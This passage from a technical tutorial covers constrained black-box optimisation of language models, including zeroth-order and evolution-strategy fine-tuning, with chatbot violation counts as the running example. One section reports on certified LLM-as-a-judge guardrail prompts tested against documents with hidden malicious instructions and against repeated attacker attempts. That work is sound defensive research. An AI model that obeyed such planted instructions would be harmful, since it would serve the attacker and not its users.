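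Adjusting the multiplier does not ensure steady progress either. *Elementwise Adaptive Random Search for High-Dimensional Constrained Continuous Global Optimization* (2025) ran an augmented Lagrangian with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also learns how much noise to add to each parameter. The problem had 5,000 parameters. The search improved its objective by 1.2% in the first 5,000 or so evaluations, moving along the edge of the feasible region, and then made no further progress in a run of 500,000. (This was a baseline for the paper's own method, in a simplified mode that made so many parameters affordable.)

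### Comparing candidates without a weight

Deb avoids weights altogether by comparing candidates two at a time under three rules:

- A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
- Between two feasible candidates, the more useful one wins.
- Between two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

These rules rank the four chatbots M, N, L, K. No rule ever compares usefulness with violations, so there is no exchange rate to set. With several limits, though, the total violation depends on the units, and Deb therefore divides each one by its own scale. For a chatbot, 12 violations against a limit of ten would count as an excess of 0.2. (A limit of zero needs some other scale.)

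The rules can discard promising candidates that are just over the limit. N beats L, although L is only two violations over and gives 520 more useful answers. A small change to L might produce a better chatbot than M, but a search that keeps only M and N will never try it. Deb reduces this risk by keeping feasible candidates that differ from one another, so early winners take over more slowly.

Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, let some infeasible candidates survive by chance. Their procedure starts from a random order and repeatedly sweeps down the list, comparing neighbours and swapping any pair in the wrong order. It compares two feasible candidates by usefulness. It compares any other pair by usefulness with probability $P_f$, and by the size of the violation the rest of the time. With $P_f = 0.45$, L beats M in 45% of their comparisons.

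Suppose the starting order is K, L, M, N. In the first sweep, the method randomly chooses to compare K with L on violations, then K with M on violations, so L and M both move ahead of K. It then randomly chooses to compare K with N on usefulness, and K stays ahead, so the order becomes L, M, K, N. After more sweeps the order might be M, L, N, K. A search that keeps the top two would then build on M and L, whereas Deb's rules would have kept M and N.

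Runarsson and Yao tested this method on 13 mathematical problems, with 30 runs of up to 350,000 evaluations on each. Setting $P_f$ to zero, which always puts feasible candidates first, gave worse results on six problems and about the same on the others. They think this is because infeasible candidates can act as bridges between separate feasible regions. Setting $P_f$ too high also hurt. At $P_f = 0.475$, only 6 of 30 runs on one problem found anything feasible. On ten of the 13 problems, the method with $P_f = 0.45$ beat a penalty that grew on a fixed schedule, by every measure they reported.

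The ranking also works with searches that average candidates instead of selecting them, because the search can turn ranks into weights. *Robust Dynamic Material Handling via Adaptive Constrained Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that the bias this adds to an evolution strategy's estimated direction is bounded. But Runarsson and Yao's problems were formulas that a computer evaluates almost instantly. Scoring 350,000 chatbots on 1,000 prompts each would take 350 million replies, so the benefit for language models of these bridges remains a conjecture.

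A tolerance that shrinks during the search lets infeasible candidates compete without relying on randomness. The search treats a candidate as feasible if $v \le b + \varepsilon$, and lowers $\varepsilon$ to zero over the rounds. With $\varepsilon = 20$, all four chatbots qualify and K wins. With $\varepsilon = 5$, L wins, and with $\varepsilon = 0$, M wins. Lowering $\varepsilon$ too fast turns the method into Deb's rules, while lowering it too slowly uses most of the search budget on candidates like K.

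The remaining method finds a Pareto set first and chooses a candidate from it later. A candidate belongs to the set if no other candidate is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. All four chatbots belong to it, since each step down the table loses useful answers but removes violations. *MOAE* (2026), a method for improving language-model agents, keeps such trade-offs during the search and leaves the choice of which candidate to deploy to a separate step. This helps when nobody has agreed on a limit yet, or when people want to see how each limit would affect the other objectives. Once the limit is known, searching the whole range of trade-offs wastes effort. Dong and colleagues point out that an entire Pareto set can lie outside the limits.

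| Method | Setting | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | $\lambda$ = 2, 20, 50 | K, L, N |
| Adaptive multiplier | $\beta$ = 0.5 | L five times, N once, and so on |
| Augmented Lagrangian | $\lambda$ = 40, $\rho$ = 120 | M |
| Deb's rules | None | M |
| Stochastic ranking | $P_f$ = 0.45 | Varies; M has the best odds |
| Tightening tolerance | $\varepsilon$ = 20, 5, 0 | K, L, M |
| Pareto set | None | All four |

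Deb's rules are a sensible default for a search that can evaluate only a few dozen candidates, since they need no tuning and never rank an infeasible candidate above a feasible one. A tolerance is worth adding if the first feasible candidates all resemble N.

### Counts, yes-or-no answers and missing scores

All of these methods work better when the search measures how badly a candidate breaks a limit. Suppose two chatbots each give 12 replies above the toxicity threshold of 0.5, but the first chatbot's replies each score 0.51 and the second's each score 0.99. The total excess over the threshold is 0.12 for the first and 5.88 for the second. A slight change could bring the first chatbot down to zero violations, but a search that uses only the count has no basis for choosing to build on it rather than the second.

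*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) ranks candidates first by the number of limits they break, then by the total size of the violations, and finally by reward. Toxicity classifier scores do not measure severity, so with these classifiers it is safer to use size only to break ties, as this ranking does, and to keep the limit itself on the count.

Some constraints return even less information than a count of violations. Le Digabel and Wild (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, sort constraints by four distinctions. The chatbot examples below are not from their paper.

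| Distinction | Chatbot example | What it means for the search |
|---|---|---|
| Quantifiable or not | A count of toxic replies, or a bare pass-or-fail verdict | Only a quantifiable constraint shows which of two failures is closer to passing |
| Relaxable or not | Too many rude replies, or a broken template that makes every score meaningless | Candidates that break a relaxable constraint can serve as stepping stones |
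| Checkable in advance or only by running | The length of a prompt, or the toxicity of the replies to it | Checking length first avoids paying for useless runs |
| Known or hidden | A written rule, or a scorer that crashes without explanation | The search discovers a hidden constraint only through failures |

The distinctions yield nine classes rather than sixteen, because a hidden constraint must be unquantifiable, unrelaxable and detectable only by running the simulation. One of Le Digabel and Wild's examples is a simulator with a warning flag for toxicity. The flag shows that the toxicity level became too high at some point, but not when or by how much.

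When a constraint returns only yes or no, Deb's third rule cannot rank infeasible candidates, so the search has no guidance until it finds a feasible one. The best remedy is to get more information, such as the classifier's score before thresholding. If that is impossible, testing each candidate on many cases gives a failure rate that can be compared across candidates. A third option is to start from a candidate known to be feasible. A chatbot that refuses everything satisfies most safety limits, although it would violate a limit on needless refusals.

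Sometimes the constraint returns no value, for example because the scoring service times out. The traditional treatment, called the extreme barrier, gives the candidate an infinitely bad score. Le Digabel and Wild report that NOMAD, a black-box optimisation program, does this for hidden constraints and for most others that it cannot quantify or relax. Another program, SNOBFIT, fills in an artificial value based on nearby candidates. Evolution strategies cannot average an infinite score, so the practical equivalent for them is to rank the candidate last. The worst option is to leave unscored replies out of the count, because a chatbot whose replies crash the scorer would then appear to have no violations.

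### The constrained cross-entropy method

Wen and Topcu (2018), in *Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied the feasible-first idea to the control of a simulated robot. Their search keeps a probability distribution over the parameters of a small neural network, which steers the robot, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a set of networks from the distribution.
2. Run each one in the simulator to estimate its average reward and average cost.
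3. Sort the networks by cost and take a fixed share with the lowest costs as the elite. If every network in that share is feasible, replace the elite with the feasible networks that earned the most reward.
4. Move the distribution towards the elite, and draw again.

Until enough networks are feasible, the search ignores reward when it chooses the elite. It does not need a feasible starting point or a derivative of the cost.

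Wen and Topcu ran four experiments in which the robot moved for 30 steps in a space with a goal region and a bad region. Each experiment had a different cost and one of two rewards, and they repeated each one five times. In the hardest case, a run counted as a success if the robot visited the goal and never entered the bad region, and the constraint required success in at least half of the runs. This cost records only whether the whole run succeeded, so a small change in the robot's action at one step rarely affects it, which makes it difficult for methods that learn from individual steps.

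Starting from random infeasible networks, the constrained cross-entropy method reached feasible ones in all four cases. CPO, a policy-gradient method designed for constraints, either needed many more runs to find a feasible network or settled on an infeasible one. In one case, the two methods were also started from feasible networks. Both soon left the feasible region, but the cross-entropy method returned much faster. In the hardest case, Wen and Topcu also tested an unconstrained policy-gradient method with a fixed penalty of 100. Every feasible network found by the penalised method earned less reward than the cross-entropy method's network.

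These networks had only two hidden layers of 30 units each. Wen and Topcu expect their method to need more samples than gradient methods on larger systems, because it doesn't use earlier runs to infer anything about untried networks. Requiring success in only half of all runs is also a weak safety standard. The experiments are good evidence for putting feasibility first when safety is measured by a coarse count, but not for using this search on networks with billions of weights.

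### Limits in prompt search

Recent work on language models applies limits mostly to the wording of prompts. Dong and colleagues' method, CAPO, keeps a pool of system prompts (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message). Another language model rewrites the prompts based on their failures. Each limit has its own multiplier, which rises while the leading prompts exceed that limit. The rewriting model also receives the multipliers, which indicate which limit needs the most attention.

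The main test covered three customer-service domains and two OpenAI models, with limits on handovers to a person, extra tool calls and prompt length. CAPO met every limit in all six combinations of domain and model. Two prompt optimisers that maximised an equally weighted score each met every limit in only one combination, and one that used Pareto ranking did so in none. The comparison slightly favours CAPO, because the baselines' scores did not account for where the limits lay, and no baseline prompt search used carefully tuned penalties.

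In a second test, the aim was to solve mathematics problems, with limits on reply length, compliance with harmful requests, needless refusals and character-counting errors.

| Prompt | Mathematics accuracy | Safety violations (limit 5%) | Needless refusals (limit 12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 93.0% | 0.8% | 17.2% |
| Pareto ranking | 89.1% | 1.6% | 13.3% |
| CAPO | 89.8% | 0% | 7.8% |
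| CAPO, all prompts eligible for rewriting | 92.2% | 3.1% | 10.2% |

Both versions of CAPO met all four limits. The version in the last row is the more accurate of the two but has about four times as many safety violations as the starting prompt, which is acceptable under the 5% limit. The rates are consistent with a test set of 128 requests, which would mean four violations against one. The airline results show the same tendency to use most of what the limits allow. One selected prompt scored 104.9 for extra tool calls against a limit of 105, and was 4,980 characters long against a limit of 5,000. Designers should therefore set the violation limit no higher than the rate they would accept in the final prompt.

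Candidates close to a limit may exceed it on new cases. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) therefore applies the limit to a cautious upper estimate of the violation rate instead of the measured rate. The guardrail is a general-purpose language model whose system prompt tells it to block or pass each input. The search maximises the share of harmless inputs that pass, subject to a limit on the share of attacks missed.

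They compare two procedures, CPS and CRISP. CPS writes 20 prompts, computes the upper estimate for each on separate test data, and picks the most useful prompt whose estimate is within the limit. CRISP runs for up to 20 rounds and keeps two populations of prompts. It rewrites certified prompts to let more harmless inputs through and uncertified prompts to catch more attacks. During the search, it gets only coarse feedback on the certification data so that it cannot tailor prompts to that data.

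The table shows results on BIPIA, a collection of documents with hidden malicious instructions, with GPT-4o-mini as the guardrail. Each result comes from test data that the search never used.

| Prompt | Attacks missed | Harmless inputs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 60% | 90% |
| GEPA, a prompt optimiser without limits | 33% | 90% |
| CPS, limit 10% | 6% | 84% |
| CRISP, limit 10% | 2% | 58% |
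| CPS, limit 20% | 12% | 86% |
| CRISP, limit 20% | 11% | 86% |
| CPS, limit 30% | 25% | 88% |
| CRISP, limit 30% | 20% | 86% |

The tests covered two guardrail models, two sets of attacks and three limits, for 12 cases in total. CRISP certified a prompt in all 12, while CPS could not certify any prompt in 4 of them and returned nothing. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the test data. However, this caution can mean blocking more harmless inputs. At the 10% limit, CRISP's prompt blocked 42% of them, while CPS's prompt met the same limit and blocked only 16%.

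### What a satisfied limit guarantees

Meeting a limit guarantees only that the measured quantity was at or below $b$ on the cases tested. Dong and colleagues accordingly describe CAPO's results as feasibility on an evaluation set. The certificate from Jawad and colleagues also covers new inputs, with at most a 10% chance of being wrong, but only if those inputs come from the same distribution as the certification data. A different mix of attacks or a new version of the guardrail model can invalidate the certificate.

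A limit on average harm also does not control how that harm is distributed. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) fine-tunes language models under a chance constraint, which caps the probability of a bad outcome instead of the average harm. Its method corrects the ordinary training direction only when the next step would break the constraint, and this correction requires the constraint's gradient. A black-box search can impose a similar cap by limiting the share of test cases that exceed a severity threshold.

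The guarantee also does not cover attackers who try repeatedly. Jawad and colleagues let an attacker make up to 100 attempts per case against the GPT-4o-mini guardrail, and counted the attack as successful if any attempt got through. GEPA's prompt missed 80% of these attacks, while CRISP's prompt for the 10% limit missed at most 7%. The certificate did not guarantee this difference, and the same CRISP prompt blocked 42% of harmless inputs.

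## Finding a direction of improvement from scores alone

The rules for handling limits can be used to compare candidates but not to generate new ones. Trying random values works when a system has one adjustable number, like the chatbot's $w$. A language model has billions, and almost no single random change to them is worth keeping. But a search can combine the scores of many random changes to estimate which direction improves fitness. Researchers call this a zeroth-order gradient estimate because it uses only function values, not derivatives.

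### Blurring the fitness function

Let $x$ be the current candidate, written as a list of $d$ numbers, and let $F(x)$ be its fitness. Let $u$ be a list of $d$ independent draws from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Gaussian smoothing replaces $F$ with its average over noisy copies of $x$:

$$F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[F(x + \sigma u)\right].$$

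The perturbation scale $\sigma$ sets how far the copies spread. $F$ may jump, but $F_\sigma$ does not, because a small move of $x$ only slightly changes how likely each copy is. The identity behind policy gradients therefore applies here too. The logarithm of the probability density of a copy $z = x + \sigma u$ has the gradient $(z - x)/\sigma^2 = u/\sigma$ with respect to $x$, so

$$\nabla F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[F(x + \sigma u)\,\frac{u}{\sigma}\right].$$

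The right-hand side contains scores and noise, but no derivative of $F$. It holds for discontinuous functions too, as Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, point out. In practice, a search draws $N$ noise vectors and subtracts the score of $x$ itself before averaging:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{F(x + \sigma u_i) - F(x)}{\sigma}\,u_i.$$

This resembles the ES update described earlier, but it measures each score against $F(x)$ instead of against the group's average.

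The subtracted term $F(x)$ is the baseline. It leaves the average estimate unchanged, because $u$ averages to zero, but makes the estimate much less variable. In the earlier example, the chatbot had 12 violations at $w = 1.0$, and noise of −1, 0.2 and 1 gave 14, 11 and 8 violations with $\sigma = 0.5$. The formula gives a slope of 4.13, meaning about four fewer violations per unit of $w$. Without the baseline it gives 2.53. If every version of the chatbot also failed the same 100 extra tests, the estimate with the baseline would still be 4.13, but the one without it would be −10.8, which has the wrong sign. This happens because the three noise values sum to 0.2 rather than zero, and without the baseline the formula multiplies that sum by the extra 100 violations.

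Mirrored sampling tests each noise vector $u$ in both directions and estimates the gradient with $\frac{F(x+\sigma u) - F(x-\sigma u)}{2\sigma}\,u$. The subtraction cancels any constant and any curvature that lowers both scores equally. The estimate has the same expected value with no baseline, with a baseline or with mirroring (*Zeroth-order Random Subspace Algorithm for Non-smooth Convex Optimization*, 2024). Mirroring $N$ directions takes $2N$ evaluations, while using a baseline takes $N + 1$. For this reason, Lang, Wang and colleagues mirror only when they use a single direction (*Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization*, 2026).

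Many searches also rescale the scores in each round. Qiu and colleagues use z-scores, as in the earlier ES example, so one learning rate works for fitness functions with very different units. They also absorb the factor $1/\sigma$ into the learning rate. Older versions of ES replaced the scores with ranks, which limit the influence of a single very bad candidate. If the three violation counts were 500, 11 and 8, the z-scores would be −1.41, 0.70 and 0.71, and the difference between 11 and 8 would almost vanish. Ranks would keep the three evenly spaced, but they would also treat a gap of one violation and a gap of a hundred as equal.

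### One violation as a step

The simplest violation has $v(x) = 1$ when $x$ is above 0 and $v(x) = 0$ otherwise. After smoothing, $v_\sigma(x)$ is the chance that a noisy copy of $x$ lands above 0, which is $\Phi(x/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. Its slope is $\varphi(x/\sigma)/\sigma$, where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The table shows the information available to a search at $x = 1$.

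| $\sigma$ | Smoothed violation | Slope | Chance that 30 copies all score the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | Effectively 0 | Effectively 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.11 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.18 | Below 0.01% |

With $\sigma = 0.5$, the edge of the safe region is two standard deviations away, so only 2.3% of copies reach it. In half of all rounds, none of the 30 copies reaches it, so every score is 1 and the estimate is exactly zero. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the edge is ten standard deviations away, and a copy would practically never reach it. The same arithmetic holds with a billion parameters if the boundary is flat and $x$ is the distance to it, because only noise in the direction of the boundary matters.

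A large $\sigma$, however, can make the search pass over a narrow safe region in favour of a broad one that is only moderately safe, because the search optimises the average over a neighbourhood. Suppose the only safe values of $x$ lie between −0.1 and 0.1. With $\sigma = 1$, a candidate in the exact middle still has a smoothed violation of 0.92, because 92% of its noisy copies fall outside the range. Favouring broad regions is not always bad, because a candidate in a broad safe region is less sensitive to small changes.

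Real violation counts are easier to optimise than a single step function. A count over a thousand prompts is the sum of a thousand steps in different places, so a small move can cross a few of them even when most are too far away to cross. Over distances larger than the gaps between steps, the count resembles a rough slope.

### What the theory guarantees for a count

The usual error bounds assume that $F$ is Lipschitz, which means that its value changes by at most a fixed number $L$ per unit of distance. Smoothing then changes the fitness by at most $L\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which shrinks to zero with $\sigma$. The survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) highlights a result by Nesterov and Spokoiny that covers Lipschitz functions with kinks and many separate peaks. A count has jumps, so no finite $L$ exists for it. Just above the edge in the step example, the true violation is 1 and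 the smoothed one is about 0.5. This gap remains however small $\sigma$ becomes.

Even when $F$ itself is a staircase, the smoothed function has a gradient, and the estimate of that gradient is right on average. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, also prove that if the fitness lies between −1 and 1, the slope of the smoothed function changes by at most $2/\sigma^2$ per unit of distance. Taken literally, this bound would allow a learning rate of only $5 \times 10^{-7}$ at $\sigma = 0.001$, whereas working runs use $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$.

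*Convergence of a class of gradient-free optimisation schemes* (Andrieu, Chopin and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for functions with bounded jumps, including noisy ones. One of its examples, the number of pairs of cases that a classifier ranks in the wrong order, resembles a violation count. The search has to reduce both $\sigma$ and its step size over time, and $\sigma$ must shrink more slowly. If the step size falls as $1/n$ over $n$ rounds, $\sigma$ must fall more slowly than $n^{-1/3}$ for exact scores and $n^{-1/4}$ for noisy ones. The slope of the smoothed function then tends to zero, so any point where the search settles is a candidate local optimum. The theorem does not give the number of evaluations needed, and it does not cover the common practice of keeping $\sigma$ fixed.

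Sarkar and colleagues show that as the number of parameters $d$ grows, the ES update converges to the ordinary derivative if $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$, even for many discontinuous functions. This limit is useless for a pure count, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. To optimise a count, $\sigma$ must be large enough that some of the perturbed copies get a different count.

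### The cost of many parameters

Close to $x$, where the fitness is roughly linear, each copy's score measures how much the fitness changes along one random direction. In a space with billions of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the best one, so the estimate consists mostly of movement at right angles to the best direction.

*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work in optimisation, reports that random search was in use for decades before anyone had bounds on how much dimension slows it. Nesterov and Spokoiny derived such bounds in a 2011 preprint. With one noise vector, the average squared length of the gradient estimate is about $d$ times that of the true gradient, where $d$ is the number of parameters. With $N$ vectors the factor is $(d + N - 1)/N$, which is about 233 million for seven billion parameters and $N = 30$. The largest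 safe learning rate falls by the same factor, so the search should need hundreds of millions of times as many steps as ordinary training.

The choice of $\sigma$ involves a trade-off between bias and variance. A larger $\sigma$ smooths the fitness function more, which biases the estimate. A smaller $\sigma$ reduces the bias, but it also shrinks the real differences between candidates, so random variation in the scores hides them. Increasing $N$ reduces the variance but not the bias.

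### MeZO

Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, showed that language models do not behave as badly as these bounds allow. Their method, MeZO, uses one mirrored pair per step. It adds noise to every weight, scores the model on a batch of examples, subtracts twice the noise, scores it again, and restores the weights before updating them. It stores only the random seed and regenerates the noise from it, so training uses no more memory than running the model. On one 80-gigabyte processor, MeZO could train a model with 30 billion parameters, whereas backpropagation with the standard optimiser could train one with only 2.7 billion.

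On a 13-billion-parameter model, MeZO came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning, or beat it, on 7 of 11 tasks. It took 20,000 steps, compared with 625 for fine-tuning, though each step was much faster. It worked only when the inputs included a prompt that posed the task in words, which suggests it depends on what the model has already learned.

Most of these runs maximised the log-probability of the right answer, a smooth quantity. Malladi and colleagues also tried optimising accuracy and F1, which have no useful derivative.

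| Task | Before training | MeZO on log-probability | MeZO on accuracy or F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment, two classes) | 79.0 | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| SST-5 (sentiment, five classes) | 35.5 | 53.2 | 48.9 |
| SNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 50.2 | 83.0 | 82.7 |
| TREC (type of question) | 32.0 | 94.3 | 68.6 |
| SQuAD (answering questions, F1) | 46.2 | 84.7 | 78.5 |

The coarse objectives always helped, but less than the smooth one did. The gap was almost zero on SNLI and 26 points on TREC. A safety team that has both a violation count and the classifier scores used to compute it therefore has reason to try searching on the scores.

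Several later methods reduce the number of evaluations. *FZOO* (2025) reports an average eightfold speed-up over MeZO when tuning all the weights, and an average gain of 5.53% when the objective is F1. Seung, Lee and Ko (*Low-Rank Curvature for Zeroth-Order Optimization in LLM Fine-tuning*) adapt the shape of the noise to the curvature they estimate, and use the other candidates' scores as the baseline for each candidate. Lang and colleagues restrict the noise to a random low-dimensional subspace and then even out the strength of the update across directions. Their method matched MeZO's accuracy on SST-2 with 24.7% of the evaluations. They also warn that using more evaluations per step brings less than proportional gains, and sometimes none.

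Sarkar and colleagues instead reduce the computation each evaluation needs. They build the noise for each weight matrix from two thin matrices, so a processor can run many candidates together. This made training about a hundred times faster at large population sizes. They used the method to train a small language model from scratch, with populations of up to 1,048,576. Qiu and colleagues, by contrast, use only 30 candidates, with right-or-wrong rewards.

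### Why 30 candidates can be enough

The leading explanation is that a pretrained model has far fewer directions that matter than it has parameters. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that tuning a small number of combined parameters can work as well as tuning all of them. Malladi and colleagues prove that if the fitness curves appreciably in only about $r$ directions, the slowdown depends on $r$, not $d$. Measuring $r$ for a large model would have taken too much compute, so they had to assume that it is small. This assumption fits well with the observation that MeZO was hardly any faster when it had far fewer parameters to tune.

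Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a consequence of the hypothesis in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*. If the number of important directions does not grow with the model, small populations should keep finding improvements in larger models. Small populations did keep finding improvements on three reasoning tasks, for models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers did not measure the curvature itself.

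Their hypothesis also explains why, with fixed settings, the reward often rises and then declines in both ES and GRPO. In their model, the search quickly makes all the progress it can in the few steep directions, while random movement keeps building up in the many nearly flat ones until it lowers the reward. Larger populations reduce the decline. The decline is another reason to save the best candidate found during the run.

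In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) examined how ES makes progress. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. They used 30 candidates per round, a $\sigma$ of 0.001 and 800 problems. Early on, many candidates beat the current model. Later, for long stretches, none of the 30 did, yet the model kept improving.

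To find out why, they drew 300 noise vectors and scored the model with each one scaled to several sizes. Vectors that did relatively well at one size tended to do relatively well at others, even at sizes where every candidate was worse than the current model. In a space with this many dimensions, all the noise vectors have almost the same length, so the general curvature lowers all their scores by about the same amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss and leaves the difference between better and worse directions.

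When Dailey and colleagues used only the best of the 30 vectors, scaled down to the length of a normal update, the model improved, but clearly less than with the full average. At this noise size, a rule that accepts a candidate only if it beats the current model would have done even worse, because for much of the run no candidate would have qualified.

They explain this with a formula for the expected gain in one step. If $g$ is now the true gradient, $Q$ the matrix of curvatures, $\operatorname{tr}$ the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, $\sigma_\xi$ the size of the random variation in scores and $\alpha$ the learning rate, the gain is roughly

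$$\frac{\alpha \lVert g\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert g\rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 \operatorname{tr}(Q^2) + \sigma_\xi^2/\sigma^2}} \;-\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\operatorname{tr}(Q).$$

The first part is the progress along the gradient. Under the square root, the curvature term grows with $\sigma$ and the variation term shrinks, so the best value is $\sigma_* = (2\sigma_\xi^2/\operatorname{tr}(Q^2))^{1/4}$. In the Sudoku runs, training at a $\sigma$ of 0.0001 or 0.00025 produced more candidates that beat the current model, but much less progress. The model always gives the same answer to the same problem, but there is still variation because tiny changes in the weights flip individual answers almost at random. Using more problems averages out this variation. If $\sigma_\xi$ falls as the inverse square root of the number of problems, 16 times as many problems would halve the best $\sigma$.

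The second part, the damage from moving sideways, is the only one that contains $N$. Once it is small, extra candidates add almost nothing, and in the Sudoku experiments the gain levelled off at about 30 candidates. The sideways movement was then still about 15,000 times as long as the useful movement. It did little harm because most directions are nearly flat, meaning that moving along them barely changes the Sudoku score. Behaviour that the fitness function does not measure could still change.

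The levelling-off also depends on a fixed learning rate. In the same formula, $\alpha$ can grow in proportion to $N$, so extra candidates can allow longer steps. Cho and Han show something similar for smooth rewards. If the total number of evaluations is fixed and the learning rate is proportional to $N$, the expected movement and its spread are the same for every $N$, at least near the starting point. For such rewards, the choice between many small rounds and a few large ones depends mostly on how many processors are available.

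Not everyone accepts that small populations work. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that plain ES is ineffective and unstable in language models, because the noise is almost at right angles to the best direction and repeated updates carry the model far from where it started. The geometry is correct, and Dailey and colleagues' factor of 15,000 is consistent with it. The dispute is over how much harm the sideways movement does, and experiments so far suggest that it often does little. The paper's remedy, searching a small space built from known directions of descent, could still reduce the number of evaluations needed.

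*Neural Thickets* (2026) makes a related but less well-supported claim, that adding random noise to a pretrained model's weights uncovers many models specialised in different tasks. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights unchanged and instead added a fixed random bias to the model's raw token scores, which worked as well or better on most reasoning tasks. The gains may therefore come from picking and combining varied answers, in which case they reveal little about the weights. This objection does not apply to ES, which accumulates updates in a single model.

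Low effective dimension is still a hypothesis, though it has reasonable support. Xin Qiu co-wrote three of the main papers behind it (Qiu et al., Liang et al. and Dailey et al.), and nearly all the tests use reasoning or classification tasks. It is not known whether safety scores have equally few important directions.

### When every answer is right or wrong

MeZO succeeds with $N = 1$, while Qiu and colleagues use about 30. Cho and Han, who count $N$ in mirrored pairs (so $N = 2$ means four evaluations), trace much of this gap to the type of reward and to z-scores. A pair yields no information when its two scores tie, which happens often if the reward is a count of right answers but practically never if it is a log-probability.

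Suppose the model answers $B$ questions and gets a share $p$ of them right, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two halves of a pair in which questions they get right. The chance of a tie is roughly

$$q \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi B\, p(1-p)(1-\rho)}}.$$

If each pair ties independently with probability $q$, all $N$ pairs in a round tie with probability $q^N$, and the round is useless. To be 95% sure of at least one informative pair, $N$ must be at least $\log 0.05 / \log q$, rounded up. Cho and Han compared predicted and observed tie rates on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with three models and four batch sizes. They tested 200 pairs in each case, without training. The two rates differed by 0.02 on average, and two to five pairs were always enough.

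The runs with $N = 2$ failed because of the z-scores. Z-scoring always turns two unequal scores into +1 and −1, whether they differ by one question or by ten, so the search took a full-sized step even when the difference was almost certainly due to chance. Without z-scores, small differences lead to small steps. Ties could not explain the failure, because with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 16 questions, accuracy collapsed even though both pairs tied in fewer than 4% of rounds.

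Cho and Han tested three models on two tasks with and without z-scores, changing nothing else. With z-scores, accuracy fell towards zero in all six combinations. Without them, it never collapsed, and it improved in every combination except the smallest model on GSM8K, which started with low accuracy. Cho and Han do not claim that $N = 2$ is always enough, or that z-scores explain the figure of 30 in Qiu and colleagues' work, where they measured neither the ties nor the effect of normalising. They suggest, as a compromise, dividing by the standard deviation only when it is above some minimum, but they did not test this.

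Under the tie formula, ties become more common as violations become rarer, which is a problem for safety. The example below uses 100 test prompts and a correlation of 0.6, similar to the value Cho and Han measured in their largest model. Its figures come from the exact probabilities because the formula is inaccurate for rare events.

| Replies that break the rule | Chance that a pair ties | Pairs needed |
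|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 2 |
| 1% | 53% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 92% | 39 |

A search that works well at first will therefore run out of information as violations become rare. Designers can counter this by using more prompts, choosing prompts that often cause violations, or using a score that varies among replies on the same side of the threshold. One pair with different scores is only the minimum a search needs, since the difference may be due to chance.

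### Choosing a search method

Plain ES gives every parameter the same amount of noise, while CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) also learns which parameters should change together. In each round it draws candidates from a normal distribution, moves the centre towards the best ones, and stretches the distribution along directions that have recently led to improvement. If two parameters help only when they rise together, the distribution becomes long and narrow along that diagonal, so fewer later candidates are wasted. CMA-ES uses only the order of the scores, so the units of the fitness function do not matter.

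Describing the cloud takes about $d^2/2$ numbers, which is a manageable 1.3 million for 1,600 parameters but an impossible $10^{19}$ or more for seven billion. Studies on language models have therefore tuned few parameters this way. Qiu and colleagues mention one that tuned 325 parameters in a model's last layer and another that tuned up to 1,600 in an adapter, a small add-on to a frozen model. Sarkar and colleagues describe a third, which trained adapters normally and then used CMA-ES to adjust only the strength of their components. This matched GRPO on mathematics in much less time.

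Bayesian optimisation suits cases in which each evaluation takes a lot of time or money. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the scores so far. The model predicts a score for any untried candidate and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The search next tests a candidate with either a good predicted score or a large uncertainty, then refits the model. Because the method reuses every earlier result, it can make progress in a few dozen evaluations. It usually works best with fewer than about 20 parameters. The standard model also assumes that similar candidates have similar scores, which is a poor assumption near a sharp step.

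Plain random search draws candidates independently and keeps the best. With 59 draws, it has a 95% chance of finding a candidate in the top 5% of the range it samples from, however many parameters there are. That helps only if the top 5% is good enough. Random search also tends to pick a candidate that scored well partly by luck, so the winner needs a second test on new prompts.

The figures in the table are rough guides, not limits.

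| Method | Number of parameters | Evaluations | Noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | Any, if good candidates are common | As many as the budget allows | Retest the winner |
| Bayesian optimisation | Up to about 20 | Tens to a few hundred, each expensive | Models the noise, but handles sharp steps badly |
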